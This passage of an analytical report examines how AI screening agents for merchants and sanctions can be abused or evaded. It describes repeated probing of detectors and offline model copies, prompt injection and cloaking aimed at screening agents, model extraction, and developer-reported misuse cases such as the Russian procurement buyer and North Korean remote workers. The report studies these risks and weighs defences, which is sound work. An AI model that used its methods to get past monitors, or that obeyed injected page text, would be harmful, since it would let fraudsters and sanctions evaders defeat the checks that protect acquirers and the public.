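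**The open-weight abuser** runs a downloaded model unsupervised and controls its instructions, outputs and parameters. In Sun and colleagues' tests, none of the small open-weight models specialised in operating screens refused any task. The abuser has to provide the hardware, which can be one consumer graphics card for a small model but is a serious expense for the largest. Technical skill is less of a limit because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users, as Tse and colleagues point out. But the open-weight abuser does not have a screening company's internal procedures or records.

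**The insider at a screening firm** is an employee or contractor with legitimate access to the agent. Insiders may be able to see the SOPs, the agent's verdicts and the history of merchant accounts, and could pass these on or run a check for someone outside. They may not need the agent's browsing skill. Tse and colleagues classify abusers by technical skill and resources, but this is of little use for insiders, whose advantage is access. Model refusals are a weak defence against insiders because their requests look like their normal work. But the firm knows who they are, can limit what each of them sees, and can log every check they run.

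## Using a detector to test whether evasion will pass

An evader who applies to an acquirer gets few chances, because each application uses up company papers and a refusal may put the acquirer on guard. With access to the acquirer's detector, or a good copy of it, the evader can test a front shop in private, alter it after each failure, and apply only with a version that passes. The same method works for an invoice or a customs declaration, and the detector may be a browsing agent, a classifier or any other program that returns a verdict. Governments may be interested too, since *Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a Royal United Services Institute paper, claims that states have begun to probe screening systems.

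### How the chances add up

Let q be the chance that one version passes, and n the number of versions tested. Each version fails with probability 1 − q. If the tests are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance P that at least one version passes is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 2%, five tries give the evader about a 10% chance and 100 tries about 87%. The evader needs 35 tries for a better-than-even chance.

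| Chance that one version passes (q) | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 3% | 14% | 46% | 95% |
| 6% | 27% | 71% | 99.8% |

The last two rows correspond to published miss rates. When Wu and colleagues asked models directly about scam sites, the models missed 3% of them. In *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025), a study of 19,131 real phishing sites, the best model missed about 6%.

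Testing is also cheap. At ScamFerret's 73 seconds and 21 cents per site, 100 tests would take about two hours and cost $21.

### Where the formula misleads

Those miss rates are averages over many different sites, but an evader tests many versions of one site. The versions are similar, so a detector that rejects one will probably reject the next for the same reason.

Suppose one front shop in ten has a 20% chance of passing with each version and the other nine have no chance, so q averages 2%. After 100 tries, nearly all the shops with a 20% chance have a version that passes, and the others have none. P is therefore about 10%, while the simple formula gives 87%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), a paper on repeated attempts by language models, gives the general formula, which replaces the single value of (1 − q)^n with its average over all cases. The result is never higher than the simple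 formula's, as long as each case's q stays the same from one try to the next.

The chance that a single try passes, q, may rise if the evader learns from failures. If q starts at 2% and grows by two percentage points with each try, the chance of passing at least once in five tries is 27%, compared with 10% if q stays at 2%. *The Retry Tax* (2026), which analyses AI agents that repeat failed tasks, excludes such learning from its calculations for this reason.

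In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured how much repeated tries help an attacker get past a language model that reviews security alerts in a simulated company network. The attacker learned only the model's verdict. Against one model, 22% of attacks passed on the first try and 56% within eight, compared with the 86% expected if the tries were independent. Against a stronger model, 17% passed on the first try and no more passed within four, where independent tries would have raised the figure to 53%. However, the study tested security alerts rather than shops, and an offline copy of a detector would allow many more than four tries.

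### What a pass on a copy is worth

With an offline copy of the detector, an evader can run as many tests as computing time allows, and nobody else sees the failures. The small agent that Chen and colleagues trained takes less than a minute for a typical task, so one computer could run more than 1,000 tests a day. Unlimited tries make it likely that the evader will find a version of the shop that passes, if one exists.

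That version must then pass the real system, which may use a different model, different instructions or more data. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) altered phishing emails in the same way and tested them on several detectors. Llama Guard 3, a model built for safety checks, missed 62% of the emails it had caught before the change, while another detector still caught all of the emails it had caught before. Even the same model may behave differently under another company's instructions. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), agents that handle email missed more than 97% of phishing under the worst instructions tested.

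An evader without the original model could train an imitation on its answers. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), an imitation of a text classifier trained this way agreed with the original in only 78% of cases. Agreement may be even lower on the versions an evader selects, because a long search turns up the imitation's mistakes, which the original may not share.

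Let r be the chance that a version which passed the copy also passes the real system. The evader's overall chance with one application is then P × r. If P is 87% and r is 30%, the copy raises the evader's chance from 2% to 26%, even though it predicts the real system poorly. Nobody seems to have measured r for merchant screening, and it would be useful for an acquirer to do so before publishing a model.

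### The precedent of antivirus checking

Malware authors have paid for this kind of private test for years. A counter-antivirus service runs a customer's file through many antivirus products and reports which ones detect it. The customer can then alter the file and test it again.

The service Scan4you operated from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, one customer used it to test malware that was later used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops in the United States. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million.

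AVCheck was among the largest later services. On 27 May 2025, US authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish police, seized four domains and the server behind them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* states that investigators had made undercover purchases and that court documents link the services to known ransomware groups. The Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* adds that police had put up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users and gathered evidence about users and administrators. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reports that in January 2026, Dutch prosecutors announced the arrest of a 33-year-old man suspected of running the service.

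Merchant screening resembles virus scanning in that a website, like a file, is easy to alter, and the test is the same whether a defender or an attacker runs it. Legitimate services also scan files with many antivirus products. The Department of Justice distinguishes Scan4you from these services partly by its secrecy: they tell users that they share uploaded files with the antivirus industry, while Scan4you promised not to. A company that lets merchants check their own shops could adopt the legitimate scanners' rule and share what it receives with acquirers, so an evader's tests would alert the people the evader hoped to fool. The rule would not reach someone running a copy of the detector offline, and police would have no central server to seize.

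The comparison is weaker in terms of coverage. A counter-antivirus service runs the actual antivirus products, or close equivalents, on the actual file, but a website test can't reveal a merchant's transaction history, refunds, complaints or links to other accounts, which an acquirer also checks. A fake handbag shop may pass every test of its pages and still attract attention when half of its customers ask for refunds.

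For some frauds, other steps are harder than passing the website test. An operator who launders payments through a harmless shop may well get that shop approved without any testing, and testing the scam site doesn't show whether the acquirer will connect it to the shop's account. Repeated testing is more useful when the evidence itself has to be false, as with an invoice for goods that never existed.

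Finally, passing a detector once helps a fraudulent merchant less than it helps malware. Malware can do its damage within minutes of getting past antivirus software, but a merchant has to keep its account long enough to collect the money, and victims eventually complain, though often late. Recorded Future describes operators who prepare for takedowns by keeping spare domains ready.

### Sites that deceive the screening agent

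A shop's operator can try to deceive the agent instead of making the shop look honest to everyone. The site may show the agent a different page from the one customers see, or include text meant to change the model's verdict, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

Popular websites turn agents away much more often than they send them a false page. In October 2026, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* compared what 4,705 popular sites sent to an ordinary browser and to a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's page fetcher uses. About 21% of the sites refused the visitor and 5% sent it a different page. Many of the differences were not specific to AI, since 2.9% of sites also changed the page for an unknown bot. Only four sites sent AI systems specially written text that they did not send to browsers. However, operators of fake shops have a stronger motive to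 send false pages, and Recorded Future reports that some scam campaigns screen visitors so that only likely victims see the scam.

Misleading text can be very effective against an unprepared model. Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, took 25 real phishing sites that four models from 2025 had all identified correctly. They then made nine altered versions of each, 225 in total, and tested the models with three sets of instructions:

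| Instructions | Least deceived model | Most deceived model |
|---|---|---|
| Short question | 52% | 78% |
| Detailed guidance on phishing | 21% | 62% |
| Detailed defence against deception | 9% | 48% |

The defence instructs the model to treat everything on the page as untrusted, can supply the real web addresses of well-known brands, and checks the answer's format. It worked best with OpenAI's GPT-5, the strongest of the four models. Newer models may be even more resistant.

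The percentages include cases where the model refused to answer or gave an unreadable answer, because either would break an automatic system. An acquirer that sends such cases to an analyst would let fewer bad sites through than the table suggests. But Koide and colleagues used a fixed set of alterations, and an evader with a copy of the detector could keep trying new ones. At a 9% success rate, five independent tries would give a 38% chance of at least one success.

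In March 2026, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described the first real-world case it had seen of a web page trying to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

### Defences and what they cost

Limiting queries reduces n. If an acquirer allows five tests instead of 100, the evader's chance of success falls from 87% to 10% in the simple formula. But 20 accounts with five tests each allow 100 again, so the limit has to apply per verified business rather than per account, and ideally to groups of similar shops. This is somewhat inconvenient for honest users, particularly payment facilitators that need to check thousands of sellers.

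The owner of a hosted model can also look for suspicious patterns in the queries it receives. The detector in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* flagged systematic copying in 84% of tests when the copier's queries made up 5% of the traffic, and in all tests when they made up at least 10%. When the copier chose less conspicuous queries, detection at the 5% level fell to 70%, but the resulting copy was less accurate. This method is better suited to catching someone who is copying a model than someone who is testing one shop, because 100 tests in a system that handles a million queries a day are 0.01% of the traffic.

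Neither measure affects an offline copy, so an acquirer also needs defences that lower r, the chance that an evasion attempt that passes the copy also passes the live detector.

One defence is to vary the checks. An acquirer might change which pages the agent opens, which questions it has to answer, when it returns and how it appears to the site. *A Whole New World* (2025) describes security crawlers that imitate different kinds of visitor to find sites that show each kind different content. The comparison method in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* found 97% of the differences planted by the researchers, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of sites. It takes about a minute per page but can check thousands of sites at once, so computing time is a minor drawback. It misses a changed picture if the text stays the same. A more serious drawback of varied checks is that two equally honest shops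 may receive different verdicts, and the acquirer will find it harder to explain why.

Delaying the answer slows each try on the real system. If the acquirer takes three days to answer, 100 consecutive applications take 300 days. Honest shops also have to wait and may choose a faster acquirer. The acquirer could instead accept a shop at once and hold back its first payouts until some customers have received their goods. This also gives complaints time to arrive, but a small shop may need the money to buy stock.

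Private signals are probably the best protection against an offline copy, because the evader cannot test against data that the copy lacks. Canale's complete system shows how these signals can limit a model's mistakes. It combined many signals about each person and device, and a fixed rule sent the most serious alerts directly to human analysts, bypassing the language model. This rule covered 80% of the attacks the system detected. An attacker who adapted to the model got none of the seven targeted attacks past it. But the system detected only 17% of attacks of a kind it had not been tuned for, so private signals do not make up for a detector tuned for the wrong attacks.

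An acquirer's main difficulty is that a new merchant has no transaction history. Links to known accounts can help at this stage, but refunds and complaints only appear later. These signals also protect the acquirer only as long as they stay private, which is one argument for giving procedures and data only to vetted users.

### Reasons and appeals

An acquirer can also withhold the reasons for its verdict. The evader then knows that a version failed but not what to change, so q does not rise quickly. Repeated testing can still help the evader, since the attacks in Canale's experiment became more successful with only verdicts as feedback.

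The burden falls on honest merchants, who made up three quarters of those flagged in the earlier example of a 97% accurate check. Defences against deception can make models wrongly flag more honest sites. Koide and colleagues tested their models on 250 honest, little-visited websites. Without the defence, the models wrongly flagged between 0.8% and 7.6% of them. With it, GPT-5 flagged 1.2%, but the small model Gemma 3 flagged 25%. A merchant that can no longer take card payments because of such a mistake needs a way to get it corrected.

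Allowing appeals helps illicit merchants less than giving detailed reasons does. In the same example, the check passed 30 illicit merchants and wrongly flagged 2,970 honest ones. If every flagged merchant may try twice more, and the chance of fooling each review stays at 3%, another 57 illicit merchants pass, for a total of 87. The 2,970 honest merchants also get a chance to have the mistake corrected. If detailed reasons raised the chance to 20% for each of the two later reviews, about 379 illicit merchants would pass in total.

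An acquirer can therefore offer appeals freely but disclose only the objections that a merchant could answer with evidence that is hard to fake. If the company's registration does not match the name on the website, the acquirer can say so, because an honest merchant can produce the right document and a reviewer can check it with the register. Telling a merchant that stock photographs contributed to the verdict would mainly teach an evader to replace them. A person with access to the private signals should decide the appeal, rather than the same model. EU banks will have less freedom to withhold reasons once the July 2027 rules apply.

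## Evidence of misuse so far

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI developers, who can see how people use their hosted models and publish some of the cases in which they closed accounts. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI publishes a similar series about ChatGPT. These reports are good evidence that someone attempted a crime with a model, but weaker evidence of how common the crime is, because developers pick the most notable cases. They are also weaker evidence of whether the crime succeeded, because developers can read the conversation but rarely see money or goods change hands.

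Experiments show what agents can do in a test, and forecasts are based largely on argument, so both are weaker evidence of misuse than a documented case. However, they cover kinds of abuse that no developer has reported.

### A buyer for Russian defence customers

The case closest to sanctions screening involves a self-described procurement manager at a design bureau in Moscow. Anthropic found that this buyer used Claude to obtain goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The goods included German-made magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields), several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrews. In briefings to the bureau's director, the buyer acknowledged that European trade controls blocked direct supply and openly described the plan as a way around them.

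The buyer used Claude to look for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, draft requests for quotes that concealed the real customer in three languages, write Russian tender documents, and calculate the cost of importing the goods through other countries. The buyer also combined Claude with browser automation agents, which collected prices and product links from online marketplaces for about 40 items per tender. An exporter's screening agent would make very similar lookups to check whether a component's price is plausible or whether a supplier normally sells such parts.

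The buyer still decided what to order and for whom, and distributors had to accept and ship the orders. Anthropic doesn't report whether anything arrived, although one letter that Claude drafted changed the recipient of an order described as already shipped. For some orders, Anthropic could not confirm that the final customer had ties to the Russian state.

The browsing mainly saved labour. If a clerk needs ten minutes to find a price and a link for each item, 40 items take almost seven hours, so the agents may have saved about a day's work per tender. The advice on intermediaries was potentially more valuable because it requires knowledge of the trade, but part of it reconstructed a grey-import route that other Russian importers already used.

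Anthropic points out that such cases are hard to detect because each request for a quote, a tender document or a supplier's details looks ordinary. In this case, the briefings revealed the purpose, but a more careful buyer would have written them without the model's help, so the model would have received only the ordinary requests.

Another of Anthropic's cases involved ownership research, which is also a central part of screening. A user in China, who claimed to edit an internal defence-intelligence publication, wanted to know who supplied a component of a foreign microwave weapon. The supply chain was deliberately obscure, so the user had Claude map the publicly reported ownership of the likely suppliers. Anthropic doesn't mention a browsing agent in this case, and the user's aim was to copy and counter the weapon, not to commit fraud. But the case shows that someone with hostile aims thought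 a model was worth using for this kind of research.

### North Korean remote workers

Some sanctions evaders deceive employers rather than banks. In 2017, the UN Security Council ordered member states to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019. When the pandemic closed North Korea's borders, the country turned to remote work. According to Arnold, it has deployed thousands of IT workers who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities, and each can bring in up to $300,000 a year. Companies that hire them unknowingly pay a sanctioned state.

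Anthropic (2025) found such workers using Claude to invent careers, adapt their résumés to job advertisements, prepare for interviews and, once hired, do the job. Front-end web development made up 61% of their activity, other programming 29%, and interview preparation 10%. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. They therefore used the model more to keep up the deception than to pass the first check, which is a reason for employers, like acquirers, to keep checking people after approving them.

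Anthropic concluded that these North Korean workers could not write basic code or professional English without help, and that AI had removed the need for the years of training that used to limit their number. The first conclusion may be too strong, because people ask a model about things they do not know, so a record of their questions makes them look less competent than they are. But even a moderate reduction in the training they need would allow North Korea to deploy more workers.

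The June edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar operation. A core group used scripts that generated résumés in a loop, each matched to a job description and an invented person. Contractors used ChatGPT to complete applications and answer interview questions, sometimes in real time. The group also tried to recruit people in the United States to receive company laptops, which others would operate from abroad. OpenAI could not determine where the users were or whether they succeeded, and says only that their behaviour was consistent with known North Korean schemes. Arnold, citing Google's threat researchers, adds that some workers have used live deepfakes to replace their face or voice in video job interviews.

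None of these accounts mentions a browsing agent, although such an agent could easily fill in job applications. Anthropic (2025) also acknowledges that the scheme worked before its operators had language models. Arnold describes a US citizen who went to prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, and lists the case among the scheme's older methods, such as forged documents and hidden locations. AI may have made the scheme cheaper and easier to expand, but its essential helpers were people with American addresses.

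### Stolen cards, scams and mass sign-ups

In the published fraud cases, the model mostly wrote text or code. The table shows five of these cases, the first four from Anthropic and the last from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

| Case | What the model did | What people did | Automation of websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card-checking shop (2025) | Wrote software that sent stolen card numbers to checking services | Ran the shop and sold the cards | No browsing agent mentioned |
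| Stolen-card shop (2026) | Helped develop the shop | Stole data and ran the shop | No browsing agent mentioned |
| Mass sign-ups (2026) | Not stated | Set up the bots and kept the accounts for later use | Bots filled in sign-up forms |
| Dating apps (2026) | Helped build the apps and wrote messages as invented people | Made video calls and followed users on social media | No browsing agent mentioned |
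| Fake dating agency (2026) | Wrote advertisements and messages | Prompted ChatGPT by hand | A chatbot talked to some targets |

The card-checking shop is relevant to the concern that browsing agents will help thieves test stolen cards. Its operator used three existing services that check whether a card still works. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote the software that switched between them when one failed and spaced out the requests to avoid attention. Criminals could already buy automated card testing, and the operator used a language model only to make it more reliable. A browsing agent that tried the same cards one at a time in shops' checkouts would be slower than these services and would probably cost more.

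The mass sign-ups are the most direct abuse of form-filling. A Russian-speaking group had bots open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. Commercial services solved the CAPTCHAs, and other automated steps got past the identity checks. Anthropic doesn't state whether a language model operated the bots, so this may be another case that didn't need one. In a related scheme, the group led victims to a lookalike website that passed their details to the real KYC check. Once the victims had proved their identities, the group took over the verified sessions. Real people can therefore be tricked into supplying the identity that an agent lacks.

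The studio behind the dating apps had to deceive reviewers, much as a fraudulent merchant does, and it used the methods of transaction laundering on the app stores. Based in China, it ran more than 20 apps and advertised them as fully human, while Claude wrote as over 4,700 invented people. The apps could send users to outside payment processors, and the studio could switch this off while Apple or Google reviewed an app. It also varied the code so that the stores would not connect the apps.

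The dating apps also show how much labour a model can replace. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or roughly 170,000 a day. A person who wrote one message every 30 seconds for eight hours would write 960, so the studio would have needed about 175 writers working every day. This greatly reduces the cost of fraud that depends on conversation. Most shops that sell fake handbags would save much less because they hardly need to talk to customers.

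OpenAI's other cases follow the same pattern. The fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, targeted men in Indonesia and pressured them into tasks that required large payments. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026), a Reuters article on OpenAI's findings, reports that the agency probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported another round of bans for romance fraud, fake investments and fake police calls run from Poipet, Cambodia.

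The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) observes that abusers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than inventing new ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that abusers typically combine models with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Defenders can therefore still look for the websites and accounts, even if they can't detect the model.

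People also use ChatGPT to identify scams, up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to an OpenAI estimate cited by CyberScoop. The estimate does not account for the money involved, and one successful scam can cost more than many correct warnings save.

### Experiments with harmful tasks

Developers' reports can't show how often an agent would carry out a harmful request, because they describe only the users the developers caught. Researchers have measured this with sets of harmful tasks, such as AgentHarm (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), which has 110 tasks in 11 categories, including fraud. The agents call simulated tools and do not operate a browser, so AgentHarm is a better test of whether agents accept harmful requests than of how well they browse.

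SafeArena, from 2025, tested agents in a browser. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 34.7% of its harmful tasks, and the open-weight model Qwen-2 completed 27.3%. These models are now old, and the figures are mainly of historical interest. A low completion rate could also mean either that the agent refused or that it tried and failed.

An agent that fails at harmful tasks because it lacks skill becomes more dangerous with each new version, while one that refuses may not. In Sun and colleagues' 2026 phone tests, willingness mattered more than skill for the best hosted models. Gemini-3.1-Pro completed most of the harmful tasks and GPT-5.4 completed very few, and refusals explained most of that gap.

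These benchmarks provide little evidence about the abuse of screening. A developer could use their results to judge whether a model will help with simple online fraud, but not whether it would help a sanctions evader prepare a false shipment.

### Arnold's forecast of AI-run sanctions evasion

Arnold's paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, is about proliferation financing, which means raising or moving money for weapons of mass destruction and buying the goods they require. The US State Department funded the research, which Arnold carried out between June and November 2025 using official reports, earlier publications and interviews with AI experts.

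The paper distinguishes AI-assisted evasion, in which a model helps with a single task, from AI-enabled evasion, in which AI runs the whole scheme. Arnold expects a shift from the first to the second and thinks governments and companies will have to adapt within three to five years. The basic methods, such as shell companies and intermediaries, would stay the same, but evaders could use them faster and on a larger scale.

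Part of the argument is that generative models can produce large numbers of convincing forgeries of the passports, ship registrations, invoices and customs papers that evaders need. Banks and customs officers often have to assume a document is genuine because they can't inspect the goods or contact the issuer. Many of their checks are also manual, so a large volume of consistent forgeries could overwhelm them.

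Arnold also argues that AI could remove the mistakes that expose evaders. Evaders have to register each shell company and keep its paperwork in order, and errors often get them caught. Several registration errors for a single ship, the *Koti*, led UN investigators to evasion networks they had not known about. Software could manage hundreds of companies without such errors, invent directors for them, and leave the companies dormant until a new sanctions listing made them useful. Arnold expects similar automation in cryptocurrency, with software splitting funds into thousands of small transactions and changing the pattern as investigators adapt.

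The most ambitious claim is that networks run by agents would survive the arrest of their leaders. Police and sanctions authorities have long tried to identify the people a network depends on, because replacing them can take months. Arnold points out that a software agent can be copied immediately.

Of these claims, the forgery argument has the best support. Banks have reported more suspected deepfakes to the US Treasury's financial-crime unit since 2023, and the North Korean workers use AI to invent identities. Arnold also gives examples of forged papers in sanctions evasion, such as false ship registrations and the fake passports a North Korean used to run hotels and casinos in Cambodia. But these show only that evaders need forgeries, and Arnold doesn't claim that AI made them. The arguments about shell companies and self-sustaining networks are mostly about what AI could do.

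The documented schemes also still depended on people. In the computer intrusions Anthropic investigated, agents did much of the work, but people chose the targets, reviewed the results and made money from them. The Russian buyer needed cooperative distributors, and the North Korean workers needed someone to receive the laptops. Investigators can still arrest or sanction these people.

Arnold's best reason for acting before such cases appear is that authorities took several years to respond on a significant scale after North Korea began using cryptocurrency in 2016. If evaders adopt agents as quickly, waiting for documented cases could again leave authorities years behind.

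### Are evaders probing screening systems?

Arnold's executive summary states that proliferators "are beginning" to use AI to probe screening systems for weaknesses, but the chapter on this threat gives no example. It describes what AI "could feasibly" do, such as using seizure and inspection records to estimate which false product description would attract the least attention. The past deceptions it mentions, including manipulated shipping records and third-country intermediaries, did not involve AI. The summary's statement is therefore better read as a forecast.

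Evidence of such probing is firmer in other fields. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When a product detected it, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected again. Scan4you's customers paid for the same kind of testing, but here the agents also made the changes.

In another case, an AI laboratory wanted Claude's reasoning to train its own model. It sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make the model reveal that reasoning. Nearly all of the techniques failed, but the laboratory then used the few that worked in a much larger campaign. Even a success rate of one in 1,000 would have produced about a dozen usable techniques.

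Both groups could try as often as they liked and see each result immediately, which a bank's screening system rarely allows. The two cases show that well-organised groups will automate this kind of search under such conditions, so the main question for a bank is how closely its system matches them.

### The Financial Action Task Force's scenarios

FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a December 2025 survey of emerging risks, describes real deepfake cases without naming the countries involved. In one, criminals combined victims' details with their own to create composite identities, which they used to get past facial recognition and open bank accounts. An identity that passes KYC checks is one of the main things a browsing agent cannot supply, so this use of AI may matter more to a fraudster than any improvement in browsing.

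FATF also describes a bank that caught a forger. The bank noticed strange payments by a company and asked for photographs of its premises. Image-analysis software found that the background of the photographs closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. The bank could compare them only because it had kept the earlier document, and the forger could not test the photographs against it.

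The second half looks ahead and sets out four scenarios:

- Criminals generate invoices and other papers to make laundered money look like ordinary business income.
- Agents shop, gamble and make small payments to move money through a series of accounts.
- Agents recruit and manage people who lend out their bank accounts, and spread the money over hundreds of these accounts.
- A specialist at a firm that sets up companies and trusts uses an AI adviser to evade sanctions. The system searches laws and company rules in many countries and ranks the routes least likely to attract scrutiny.

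FATF says that several of the scenarios draw on real cases but does not identify which ones. The scan lists laundering run entirely by agents as a potential risk, so FATF apparently did not regard it as established.

The sanctions adviser scenario has since partly happened. The Russian buyer in Anthropic's report used Claude for much of this research. In Arnold's terms, the case was AI-assisted, because the buyer directed the work and Anthropic doesn't describe a system that compared many countries' laws or chose a route by itself.

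FATF also warns that criminals could use AI to study official guidance and learn which warning signs to avoid. A person can read the same documents, many of which FATF publishes, so AI's advantage would be comparing a large number of them quickly. FATF gives no example of anyone doing this, and it would be difficult to prove because a well-made shell company looks much the same whether its owner or a model read the guidance.

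### Whether anyone has repurposed a screening agent

None of these cases involves misuse of a merchant-screening or sanctions-screening agent. The Russian buyer's task came closest, but the buyer used a general model and ordinary browser automation.

However, criminals have taken over other companies' AI systems. Several groups in Anthropic's report stole API keys, which let a company's software use a hosted model, and ran their own attacks at the company's expense. One used a stolen key for about three weeks. The Russian-speaking group behind the mass sign-ups also planted malicious instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then exposed its credentials. The group tried the same approach on about thirty AI companies in four days.

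A screening agent could be vulnerable to this because it reads pages written by the people it is investigating. A stolen key would give the thief only a general model, which is easy to get elsewhere. An attacker who controlled the agent might also reach its standard operating procedures, past verdicts and merchant records.

The lack of a public case is only modest evidence that such abuse does not happen. Screening agents are new, and most run inside companies that have little reason to publicise a breach. An insider's misuse would look like normal work. Developers also cannot see what people do with open-weight models. When Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to help build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, the platform kept running because it used models on local computers.

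Another, simpler explanation is that the abusers developers have caught already had general models that could write their letters, build their shops and look up their suppliers, so most would have gained little from an agent trained to screen merchants.

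## Refusals, limited permissions and agent identification

Most abusers in the published cases used hosted models, whose developers can stop some abusers through refusals and monitoring. A company that runs a screening agent can also restrict what the agent does in the browser, and website operators can ask agents to identify themselves.

### Refusals and usage monitoring

An acquirer's analyst doing a routine check might ask a browsing agent to list the companies that process a shop's payments. So might a journalist, a salesperson for a rival payment company or a card thief. They would all use much the same words, so the model cannot distinguish between them from the request.

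Bayes' rule shows how much more a developer would need to know:

odds of abuse after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often abusers produce the evidence as honest users do. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about payment processors is an abuser, so the odds of abuse are 1 to 999. Abusers and honest users word the request alike, so it has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and doesn't change the odds. A model that refused the request would turn away 999 honest people for each abuser it stopped.

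The user's later actions are more informative, and even weak signals add up over a session. An analyst compares the answer with the merchant's file and moves on, while a card thief continues to the checkout and enters cards in several people's names. If abusers did this 200 times as often as honest users, the probability of abuse would rise to about 17%. If the account had also done the same in dozens of unrelated shops, and this was 20 times as common among abusers, the probability would be about 80%. These ratios are invented, and multiplying them assumes that the two signals are independent, which is only roughly true.

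The developer can also check whether the account belongs to a known business or shares a payment card with accounts the developer has already closed. The model usually has none of this information when it decides whether to refuse, so a separate monitoring system has to use it.

Monitoring reveals the pattern only after the thief has tried some cards. It also covers only one developer's service. If someone researches shops with one company's model and visits the checkouts with another's, each company sees only part of the activity, and the research looks innocent on its own.

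Refusals are a particular problem in screening because legitimate work sounds criminal. The agent looks for counterfeit bags, unlicensed pills and forged invoices, and it may have to add items to a basket at a shop that it suspects of fraud. A model that refuses requests because they contain suspicious words would hinder an investigator more than it would hinder an abuser who describes the task neutrally.

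An agent's other instructions may also discourage refusal. In RiskWebWorld, Chen and colleagues gave the agents standing instructions that the user's request "has the highest priority" and that the model should make the user happy. Other agents built on the same open-source framework may start with similar instructions. Whether such an agent refuses then depends largely on the model's training.

OpenAI and Anthropic both prohibit fraud in their usage policies. These policies give them grounds to close an account but do not make an ambiguous request easier to judge. OpenAI's system card for Operator, a browsing agent it released in January 2025, describes more specific safeguards. Operator had to refuse harmful tasks, ask the user to confirm consequential steps such as placing an order, and have the user watch it on sensitive sites such as email. The confirmations protect users from the agent's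 mistakes and from pages designed to mislead it, but they do little to prevent fraud by the user, since a thief who wants the order placed will confirm it.

Refusals and monitoring work best against outsiders who use a hosted model, though they can try a more compliant model if one refuses. These measures do nothing to stop an abuser who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The employer can do more than the developer about insider abuse, because it can compare each check with its list of open cases and ask why an employee examined a merchant that nobody had assigned.

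### What one merchant check needs

A company can also limit the damage by giving the agent only the permissions each step requires. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy for agents that handle money. At the lowest level, the agent only gives advice and people take every action. At the next, it carries out types of transaction that people have approved in advance, within strict limits, and people decide the exceptions. At the two higher levels, the agent acts on its own, with either periodic review or no review of individual transactions.

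A merchant check rarely needs more than the two lowest levels. The table shows the permissions for a full check of the handbag shop.

| Step | What the agent must be able to do | What the company can block |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's pages | Open links and scroll | Typing, logging in, paying |
| Find the company's owners | Type a name into an approved register's search box | Every other form on the site |
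| Follow a parcel | Type a tracking number on an approved courier's site | Changing the delivery, logging in |
| Find the payment processor | Fill a basket and enter test details at the checkout | Submitting the payment |
| Make a test purchase | Pay once, after a person approves | Any other payment |
| Report the result | Add a note to the merchant's file | Approving the merchant or closing its account |

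"Read-only browsing" is hard to define because a register's search box may use either the kind of web request that fetches a page or the kind that submits data. If the company blocked all submissions, the agent could not look up owners in some registers, so the rule has to depend on the site and the form. Software outside the model should enforce the rule, because it would still block a payment click if a deceptive page led the model to ignore its instructions.

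A list of approved sites works for registers, couriers and customs offices, because the company knows their addresses in advance. It doesn't work for shops, because an illicit shop may send customers through a second domain to pay, as hundreds of the sites in ScamMagnifier did, and an agent confined to the declared address would miss this. The company could let the agent follow the shop's links to any site, but only to read. If the links lead to another checkout, the agent would need a new permission before filling in anything there.

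Human approval is the safest limit but also the most expensive. If an acquirer ran 100,000 tasks a day with ten steps each, and a person spent 30 seconds approving each step, approvals would take about 8,300 hours a day, or the full working day of more than 1,000 people. If only 5% of tasks required approval, once each, approvals would take about 42 hours, which five or six people could manage. It therefore makes sense to reserve approval for checkouts and payments. Keeping the number of requests low also helps because people who approve hundreds a day may stop reading them.

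### Isolated browsers and logs

Chen and colleagues ran each RiskWebWorld task in a new browser on a cloud server. The agent's program controlled this browser through a remote connection with its own trace ID. After the task, the system discarded the browser's state, its temporary files and other traces of the session.

This isolation protects Ant's own computers if a page contains malicious software. It also stops logins and cookies from carrying over from one investigation to the next, and sensitive data from piling up in old browsers.

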